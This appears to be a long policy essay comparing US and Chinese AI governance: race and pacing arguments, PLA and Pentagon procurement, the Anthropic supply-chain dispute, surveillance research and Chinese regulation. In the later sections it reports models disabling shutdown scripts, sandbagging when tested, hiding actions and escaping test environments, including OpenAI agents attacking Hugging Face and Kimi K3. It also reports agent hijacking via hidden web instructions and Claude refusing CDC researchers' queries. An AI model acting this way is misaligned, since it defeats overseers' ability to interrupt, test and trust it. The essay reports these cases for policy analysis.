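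Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among developers in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. If the second step slowed American companies by more than their lead over China, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, so he wanted the lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Anthropic has made a similar case, arguing that democracies already hold a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

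Amodei's limit matches the formula when hostility is 1, because the leader can then do only as many months of safety work as it has lead. Suppose complete safety takes 24 months of extra work and the lead is seven months. Δ is then 7/24, or 0.29, and the leader can reach a safety level of 0.29. If hostility is only 0.5, the leader can reach 0.58, or 14 months of work, because the team behind would rather come second than win with a dangerous AI. An American government that assumes complete hostility when the true level is 0.5 therefore gives up half the safety it could have had. The signs that Beijing isn't racing to build superhuman AI make complete hostility a doubtful assumption.

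Amodei's limit is also based on Chinese progress being independent of American progress, although distillation links the two closely. Suppose American developers work at half speed for a year and make six months' worth of progress. If Chinese developers make 12 months' worth, a lead of seven months shrinks to one. If they make only nine months' worth because they have less to copy, the lead is still four months. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might even preserve the whole lead, because Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to copy them.

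Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion from the chip figures. He thinks the real American advantage is a lead of several years in computing power, which would remain if developers capped their research spending. By IFP's conversion, giving up half their computing power would set American developers back only about three months. Both arguments depend on chip controls continuing to work, and neither would hold if someone stole the leading models.

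The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the lead is far too short for what Amodei wants. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting to very low risk would take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

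American companies also race one another, and in the model the gap between the top two teams matters most. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all just released new models, so the gaps between them may well be shorter than the seven-month gap with China. A lead over China gives none of them time to slow down if the others carry on, which is why Amodei wants developers in democracies to agree on limits.

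### Qian's reply

Qian objects that the plan has no point at which the lead becomes large enough. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could comfortably slow down, and asked how big. Nobody had a clear answer, but in practice it seemed to be that larger was always better.

Qian thinks the fear of China depends only partly on measured capability. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year, yet people keep describing China as catching up. When tests show an American lead, they point to Chinese electricity, data or engineers, or to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models. Qian argues that several of these advantages are smaller than people think and would have little effect on who leads during a slowdown. Some are official goals that foreigners have mistaken for achievements. If people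 always find new reasons to worry, those who promise to slow down after getting further ahead will never do so.

This is a strong objection to Amodei's wording, because the goal of keeping the lead "as large as possible" has no stopping point. It is weaker against the underlying worry, because seven months might matter a great deal if self-improving AI turned a short lead into a permanent one. Supporters of pacing could answer Qian by stating in advance the lead at which a slowdown would begin and who would measure it.

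### Beijing's response

China's Foreign Ministry rejected Amodei's essay two days after he published it. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The Korea Times reported that Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. President Trump was also critical, calling efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

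Guo did say that all parties should work together on AI, and later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Beijing objected to a proposal that asked for China's cooperation while trying to keep China behind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes the same criticism, using a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. According to the article, a greater fear of catastrophe in the country behind ends that sprint, but cutting its chip supply does not. The article also suggests that the essay could have included more about sharing incident information with Beijing.

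According to the article, an agreement to limit how fast AI improves itself would also probably be impossible to verify. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

Export controls could also increase China's hostility along with the American lead. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but hostility from 0.5 to 0.75, the level of safety the United States could maintain would stay at 0.4. Hostility here means how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be, so the angry tone of Beijing's spokesman is poor evidence that it has risen that much. But a policy meant to allow more time for safety has to be judged by its effect on both the lead and hostility, and so far only the lead has been measured.

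## How armed forces and police draw on civilian AI companies

Much of the American fear of Chinese progress in AI concerns how the PLA would use it. The armed forces and police of both countries buy AI from civilian companies, so the danger of a model depends partly on who buys it and whether its developer can refuse to sell to them.

### Military-civil fusion as written

Military-civil fusion is older than Xi Jinping's leadership. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods too, mainly to help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi later made it central to his defence plans. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), the policy aims to move civilian technology into the PLA and to make China's inefficient arms makers compete for contracts. Officials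 now use the term less often in public, for unclear reasons, but the goals have stayed the same.

Most of the policy's tools are financial. Registered military suppliers can get subsidies, and a company that completes one public contract may be invited to bid for others that outsiders never see. Those contracts often have higher profit margins than civilian sales. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* also lists tax incentives for companies that adapt civilian products to military use. Beijing has also changed its procurement rules to let more civilian companies compete, with mixed success.

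The power to compel companies comes from more general laws. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the government requisition civilian resources.

China borrowed some of its ideas for combining defence and commercial research from the United States. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* describes parallels as well as differences between the two countries' approaches. The American government also has a law for compelling companies, the Defense Production Act, and threatened to use it against an AI developer in 2026.

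### Whether every Chinese company serves the PLA

During the first Trump administration, officials including Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited military-civil fusion to justify a wide range of policies towards China. The broadest version of their argument is that every Chinese technology company is an arm of the PLA. Remler's claim that no company can refuse the Party supports this view, because even a company with no military customers might later have to serve the PLA.

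In CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai found that the strategy had run into problems with procurement, secrecy and trust. Established arms makers had the contracts and connections, outsiders struggled to learn what the PLA wanted, and the PLA and private companies were wary of each other.

In a companion article for CNAS (2021), Kania and Laskai wrote that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the PLA. But they criticised the Trump administration for calling TikTok an active participant in military-civil fusion with little evidence that it had harmed national security. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that the policy was still an important part of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States.

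Procurement records can settle only part of this disagreement because they show what the PLA gets in an ordinary year but not what it could demand in a war.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and his co-authors work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used the models to extract the details, and checked some of the results by hand. Their definition of AI was broad enough to include drones, virtual reality and factory robots.

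In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers sorted the 338 that won two or more by what they disclosed about their ownership. The largest group was made up of 243 companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. The group won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two.

| Supplier | Known value of contracts | Average contract | Recorded bids that won |
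|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

State-owned companies won about 63% of the contract money for which the recipient and amount are known. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts.

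iFlytek Digital was the only company reporting no state ownership that won as many as 20 contracts. Its contracts included speech translation and decision-support software. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, which played a key part in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, and iFlytek executives were behind the group that took it over. McFaul and colleagues think many other companies that reported no state ownership have hidden or informal ties to the state.

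These results support parts of both views. The PLA still gives most of the money to its traditional suppliers, but newer companies win nearly the same share of their recorded bids. These win rates are probably overstated for all three groups, because each notice names only the three strongest bidders. The results don't show whether fusion policy helped the newer companies, as the PLA may simply have liked their products.

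Some civilian universities have also become regular suppliers. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The work included tracking fast-moving targets and quickly generating designs for underwater drones.

The 2,090 public notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, which is small compared with the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its armed forces each year. The true total is almost certainly higher because secret contracts are missing. The number of notices grew by about 20%, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

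Requests for proposals give more detail about what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of them from the same two years. The PLA sought software to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from many sources. Other projects aimed to predict social unrest and identify the political views of foreign populations. Many of the requests set short deadlines, which allow fast and fairly cheap experiments.

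An earlier study of nearly 350 contracts from 2020, described on CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion* page, found that the PLA was less interested in command and targeting systems than in other uses of AI. Most of the command and targeting systems it bought seemed designed to help people make decisions, and the researchers saw no focus on automated nuclear launch. Secret programmes might differ from what these contracts show.

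### Language models in the PLA

The contracts in the CSET study end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to perform combat-support tasks autonomously. The tenders and the trade-show vehicle are evidence of interest, but they do not prove that soldiers rely on these models.

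The tenders also do not prove that DeepSeek worked with the PLA, because anyone can download its open-weight models. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. This claim is more serious, but the official gave no public evidence for it.

American open-weight models can also reach the Chinese military. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use and the company called the project unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take back a model the researchers had already downloaded. Chinese and American developers that publish their models' weights largely give up the power to refuse a customer.

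Chinese defence experts are less confident about military AI than one might expect from the number of projects. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of their Chinese-language journal articles. The experts complained about poor military data, inadequate networks and sensors, and the difficulty of testing systems for battlefield conditions. Some also doubted that commanders could trust the systems' output. The PLA has little recent combat experience, so it may find these problems harder to fix than the American armed forces do. The articles predate the latest language models. Those models may have eased some of the technical problems, but they still produce errors that sound confident.

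### The Pentagon and the frontier developers

American companies have also become more willing to do military work. After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. A few months later the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

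One such agreement, worth up to $200 million, could exceed a third of the total value of the contracts in CSET's two years of PLA notices. This does not prove that the Pentagon spends more on AI, because it may spend less than the maximum and the PLA's secret contracts could be large. The Pentagon made these agreements directly with the developers of frontier models, while most of the PLA's public contracts went to makers of more specialised products.

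Anthropic's agreement led to the most public dispute so far between an AI developer and its own government. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described its origins in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, permitting offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

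These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Judge Lin pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it.

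The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person, even without bad intentions |
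| Ruling on the Pentagon's motive | It punished Anthropic for criticising the government | It responded to a refused contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude after delivery. By the time of the San Francisco ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any comparable model. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish a critic. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

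The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that there was a danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Judge Lin, that agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

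The exclusion from Pentagon contracts therefore still stands, though the wider bans do not. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because since 2018 it had overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive.

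### What refusal costs

A company can refuse the Pentagon and survive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed the figure. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, so investors evidently did not think the dispute would ruin it.

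A smaller company might not have managed this, since many suppliers depend on the Pentagon or its contractors for most of their income and could not pay for two lawsuits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one case to create legal risks for everyone who uses Anthropic's models in federal work. If the ruling stands, other developers will enter negotiations knowing what might happen if they refuse.

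One company's refusal may also do little to prevent the use it objects to. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's models also supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Ruling out a use of AI altogether would require every capable supplier to refuse it or Congress to prohibit it.

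There is also a democratic argument against letting companies set such limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the armed forces cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company might block a use of AI that most people consider necessary. The argument is weaker when the disputed use is surveillance of those same voters. It also supports changing suppliers more strongly than it supports penalties that affect a company's other customers.

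In China, no leading AI developer has had a comparable public dispute with the PLA. This could mean that companies always comply, or that they object in private. The CSET study suggests that the PLA seldom needs to force anyone, since 3,789 organisations bid for its contracts. A company that does not want the work can choose not to bid, though it would lose some revenue and subsidies.

A direct request from the Party would be harder to refuse, because a Chinese developer has no independent court to protect it from penalties like Alibaba's fine. American companies have more power to refuse, but the Anthropic case has made that power look less secure than it did in 2025.

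### Facial recognition and protest

Police forces need much less advanced AI than armies do, and China has used facial recognition on a large scale for years. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examines whether protests lead Chinese officials to buy more facial recognition technology, whether it then reduces protest, and what happens to the companies that supply it.

The economists compared more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

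The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. Comparing protests before and after the purchases would not have been enough, because a protest movement may fade by itself. People are more likely to protest on a pleasant day, and the weather does not depend on how many cameras officials buy. The researchers found that good weather led to fewer additional protests in places with more facial recognition technology, as would be expected if the technology suppresses protest.

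AI companies benefited too, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers, as in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. The companies also became more likely to export. Unrest thus led to purchases that helped suppress later unrest and strengthened the industry.

The weather comparison makes it unlikely that protests declined for unrelated reasons, but it cannot fully isolate the effect of the software, because a city with more cameras may also have more officers or make more arrests. The database depends on news coverage, so it misses protests that censors kept out of the press. The findings concern facial recognition and do not establish that language models would have the same effect.

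The local governments in this study were customers. They did not need to own the companies or choose their research goals, so even a market-led surveillance industry can strengthen an authoritarian government.

American police use the technology during unrest too. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law-enforcement officers. Twenty owned or used facial-recognition systems. Six had used them on images of the protests and riots after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and said they were looking for criminal suspects.

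This is evidence that the technology is used the same way in the United States, but not that it has the same effect, because the GAO did not measure whether the searches discouraged lawful protest. Congress and the public could at least read about the searches, and people can sue over mistakes. A man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match won a settlement in 2024 that restricts the department's use of facial recognition. But such remedies usually come years after the harm, and they protect people only as long as officials obey the courts.

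### Which dangers these ties increase

Close ties between AI companies and armed forces are most likely to increase the danger of hasty deployment. A system that works well in an office may fail against an enemy who jams its sensors or feeds it false data. The PLA's short deadlines allow quick experiments, which are fairly safe if engineers use them to find faults but less safe if officers put the results straight into service. The Pentagon's demand to use models for any lawful purpose creates a similar danger if the Pentagon overrides a developer's warning that a model is not reliable enough.

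Hasty deployment can make military escalation more likely. Suppose a warning system reviews 1,000 troop movements a year, one of which is the start of an attack. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, officers get about ten false alarms. If poor testing leaves that rate at 5%, they get about 50. They may then learn to ignore the system, or mistake an exercise for an attack during a crisis. The danger is greatest when both countries use such systems, because one side's reaction to a false alarm looks like a real threat to the other. Leaders' promises to keep humans in control help only if those humans have time to check the software's warnings.

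The danger of repression depends more on who controls the police than on military-civil fusion. Local governments made the purchases studied in *AI-tocracy*, and would probably have continued to do so without any policy of sharing technology with the PLA. Fusion can increase the danger when a company such as iFlytek Digital adapts similar tools for both the police and the PLA.

Fusion has much less effect on accidents inside a developer's own laboratory. An average contract of $170,000 is too small to influence how a company trains a frontier model, and nothing in the CSET study suggests that the PLA is paying for attempts to build superhuman AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, without any military order. Criminals can also use a downloaded model for a cyberattack without any link to the military. Reducing these risks therefore depends mostly on how developers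 test and protect their models.

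## What each government requires of AI developers

Chinese developers must comply with many more binding rules than American developers before they can offer a model to the public. But most of those rules concern the content a model generates for users, and they apply only to companies that provide a service to the public.

In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's rules depend mainly on whether a company provides generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, to the public in mainland China. If it does, regulators can examine how the company trained the model as well as what the finished service does. The rules mostly don't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

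### Before a public launch

The earliest binding duty is an ethics review. On 2 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued final rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they go ahead. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the research group Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, notes that the draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final rules dropped. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. An institution can pay an outside centre to do its reviews, but the same centre cannot do both the first and second reviews of a project.

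An ethics committee could stop a dangerous experiment before it starts, but a company's own committee has little reason to block the company's most important project. When the rules came out, two standards bodies were also still planning the detailed criteria for assessing risk.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services regulate how companies handle training data and how workers label it, and they let regulators inspect both the data and the algorithms. Many services also need a security assessment and an official registration before launch.

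Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, writes that this scrutiny is mainly meant to check whether models follow China's censorship rules. The 2023 measures require public AI products to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to undermine the state. The China Media Project describes sample test questions that treat Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity" and suggest that academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism or extremism.

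The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by the advocacy group Human Rights in China cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements becoming more common in Chinese technical standards for AI. Under "content security", the standards list departures from the Chinese Communist Party's account of events.

### After a public launch

Once a service is running, its provider must control illegal content, protect users and label what the AI produces. Labels address misuse by making it harder to pass off a fake video as real, though someone who wants to deceive people may remove them.

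The newest binding rules concern AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules apply to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt ordinary tools such as tutoring bots. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services.

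The agencies softened other parts of their published draft. It had required a person to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal, but the final version requires "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. Even so, Sacks heard from many Chinese technology companies last summer that they were worried about complying, and some removed their AI agents from app stores.

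These rules protect users from psychological harm, so censorship alone can't explain them. Such harm is a real danger, but it isn't one of the four large-scale harms that matter most in this comparison.

According to Sacks, China's Supreme People's Court ruled in September 2026 that companies that make or sell AI systems can be liable when those systems injure people or damage property. Scholars with government ties have also proposed requiring an AI provider to prove it was not responsible, rather than requiring the victim to prove that it was.

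### Rules for agents

Chinese regulators became much more interested in AI agents in early 2026, when a program called OpenClaw spread quickly in China. OpenClaw can open files, run commands and use other software on its owner's computer, so a malicious plug-in or a hidden instruction on a web page can make it act against its owner. The industry ministry issued a warning in February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team followed in March. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". According to AI Safety in China, that title passed a million views on the social network RedNote.

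In May, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. These instructions are general, so a company could claim to follow them without passing any particular test.

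TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has been working on more specific requirements. It set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 and published a 90-page report on agents that spring. The report identifies 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools, and proposes eight new standards. In July, TC260 published an advisory practice guide on deploying agents, and on 18 September it released a draft of a second advisory guide, on developing them, for comment.

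China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's longer version of the report. Concordia belongs to TC260's working group, so Tse is well informed but not neutral. The safety standard's value will depend on unsettled details, including whether it covers agents that a developer uses only in its own tests, like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

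| Requirement | When it applies | Status | Main harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Before a project goes ahead | Binding | Depends on the project; could include loss of control |
| Rules on training data | Before launch of a public service | Binding | Unlawful content and misuse of data |
| Security assessment, registration and content tests | Before launch of a public service | Binding | Mainly threats to the political order |
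| Labels on AI content | After launch | Binding | Misuse, especially deception |
| AI companion rules | After launch | Binding | Psychological harm, especially to children |
| Joint guidelines on agents | Development and use | Policy guidance | Loss of control and misuse |
| TC260 practice guides on agents | Development and use | Advisory | Loss of control and misuse |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | All stages | Advisory | All four, as well as political and economic threats |

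The legally binding rules mostly cover content and consumers, while most work on loss of control is still advisory. The agent standard would be the first important exception.

### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework in the last row is the best record of how official Chinese thinking about loss of control has changed. TC260 has published three versions under the CAC's guidance, with help from universities, research institutes and companies.

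In the first, from September 2024, TC260 treated loss of control as a future possibility. It wrote that it could not rule out AI one day obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and competing with people for control.

The second version, of September 2025, added the possibility that an AI's intelligence would leap suddenly and unexpectedly before it did these things. It also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes its requirement that "humans retain the final decision-making authority" and its suggestion of "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This version also covered the danger that AI could teach terrorists about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260's remedy was to keep sensitive material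 on these subjects out of the training data.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee writes that AI is already speeding up its own development through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to make better ones, and that people should watch closely whether the technology might advance beyond their ability to predict and control it. One of the framework's five governing principles now ends with the aim of ensuring that AI "always remains under human control".

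In this version, TC260 also describes loss of control as something that has partly begun. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models hid their actions or deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score, which closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in July. TC260 warns that such behaviour could make a model harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable.

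TC260 names no companies in these examples, and the best-known incidents of this kind were American, so including the examples did the committee little political harm. But Chinese models can misbehave in similar ways. In August 2026, researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had evaded a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the new framework "is not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Zhao points out that the framework asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legal right to observe that training.

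Such advice can become binding fairly quickly in China. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and the labelling standards were in effect within about a year. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The third framework's appendix on managing the risks of agents may give companies an idea of what the mandatory standard will contain.

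### Plans for a general AI law

China has no single law covering all of AI. It has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws and write separate rules for each new problem. A recent revision of the cybersecurity law mentions AI, but according to *AI Safety in China*, it created no new binding duties for AI developers.

Three groups of legal scholars have proposed a general law. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor extreme risks throughout a model's life, prepare for emergencies and prevent disasters that a loss of control might cause. The group at the China University of Political Science and Law has also begun to emphasise extreme risks.

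The third proposal, published by scholars at Nanjing University in April 2026, is only 13 pages long and would leave most details to later regulations. It would prohibit large-scale unlawful surveillance and limit how the state itself uses AI. Both provisions address concentration of power, which existing Chinese rules hardly cover. Their effect would depend on who decides what surveillance is unlawful, and in China that is unlikely to be a court that can overrule the Party.

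Chinese officials and state media have given mixed signals about a unified AI law. In April, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In August, a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. It is unclear whether or when the government will adopt a law, but one would matter most for frontier risks if it applied to training as well as to services offered to the public.

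### What the Ministry of State Security fears

The difference between the two meanings of *anquan* was especially clear in September 2026. On 13 September, the day before TC260 released its new framework, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI risks in a magazine run by the CAC. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called hostile forces' use of generative AI to spread political rumours and stir up conflict "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". Sacks adds that he described it as cognitive warfare.

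Chen's other concerns were mostly about foreigners too. He wrote that foreign spies use AI to collect Chinese secrets, and that some Chinese users send sensitive information abroad by entering it into foreign AI products. He also counted other countries' restrictions on technology exports as a security problem. He recommended stronger security reviews, a national platform for monitoring AI risks, and faster work on laws covering AI research and development.

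Officials in Washington would recognize some of these fears. Chen warned, for instance, that AI makes it easier to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure. But in China Daily's account, all of the danger comes from people who use AI against China, not from AI acting on its own.

The CAC combines the two approaches. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, listed five challenges at a press conference on 1 September. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she spoke of advanced models that had escaped test environments and entered real systems. She also complained of "technological hegemony", including misleading foreign test reports meant to discredit other countries' models. If Chinese officials treat unfavourable test results as foreign attacks, they may be slower to act on a real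 fault found by a foreign laboratory.

### Sacks's objection

Sacks thinks that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation but are only part of it. She often hears Western commentators say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants to protect only the Communist Party. She writes that people use this idea to argue against new safety rules in the United States.

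One of Sacks's examples is a September report on frontier AI risks, linked to the CAC. It covers dangers ranging from attacks on power and health systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and recommends testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Sacks says a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European one. She also thinks the Party sometimes responds to public complaints because this helps it stay in power. When Baidu launched a fleet of driverless taxis in Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers got the leadership's attention. Chinese courts have also ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI.

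Sacks gives good evidence that Chinese policy serves several purposes, but less evidence about what officials would do if those purposes conflicted. A rule against suicidal chatbot conversations doesn't threaten the Party, so it isn't evidence of whether the Party would accept serious political damage for the sake of safety.

The interests of the Party and the public largely coincide on preventing loss of control of AI. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI outside human control would also be outside the Party's control, so a government obsessed with staying in power has its own reasons to prevent that. This may explain why the subject has reached the highest level of Chinese politics. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. The Party has much less reason to prevent harms that strengthen it, such as AI surveillance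 of its critics.

### Control and speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, offered another reading, that China is weighing control against speed. Official documents support this. In its 2026 framework, TC260 calls AI innovation "the first priority" and presents risk prevention as a way to support it. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in practice as well as in its statements.

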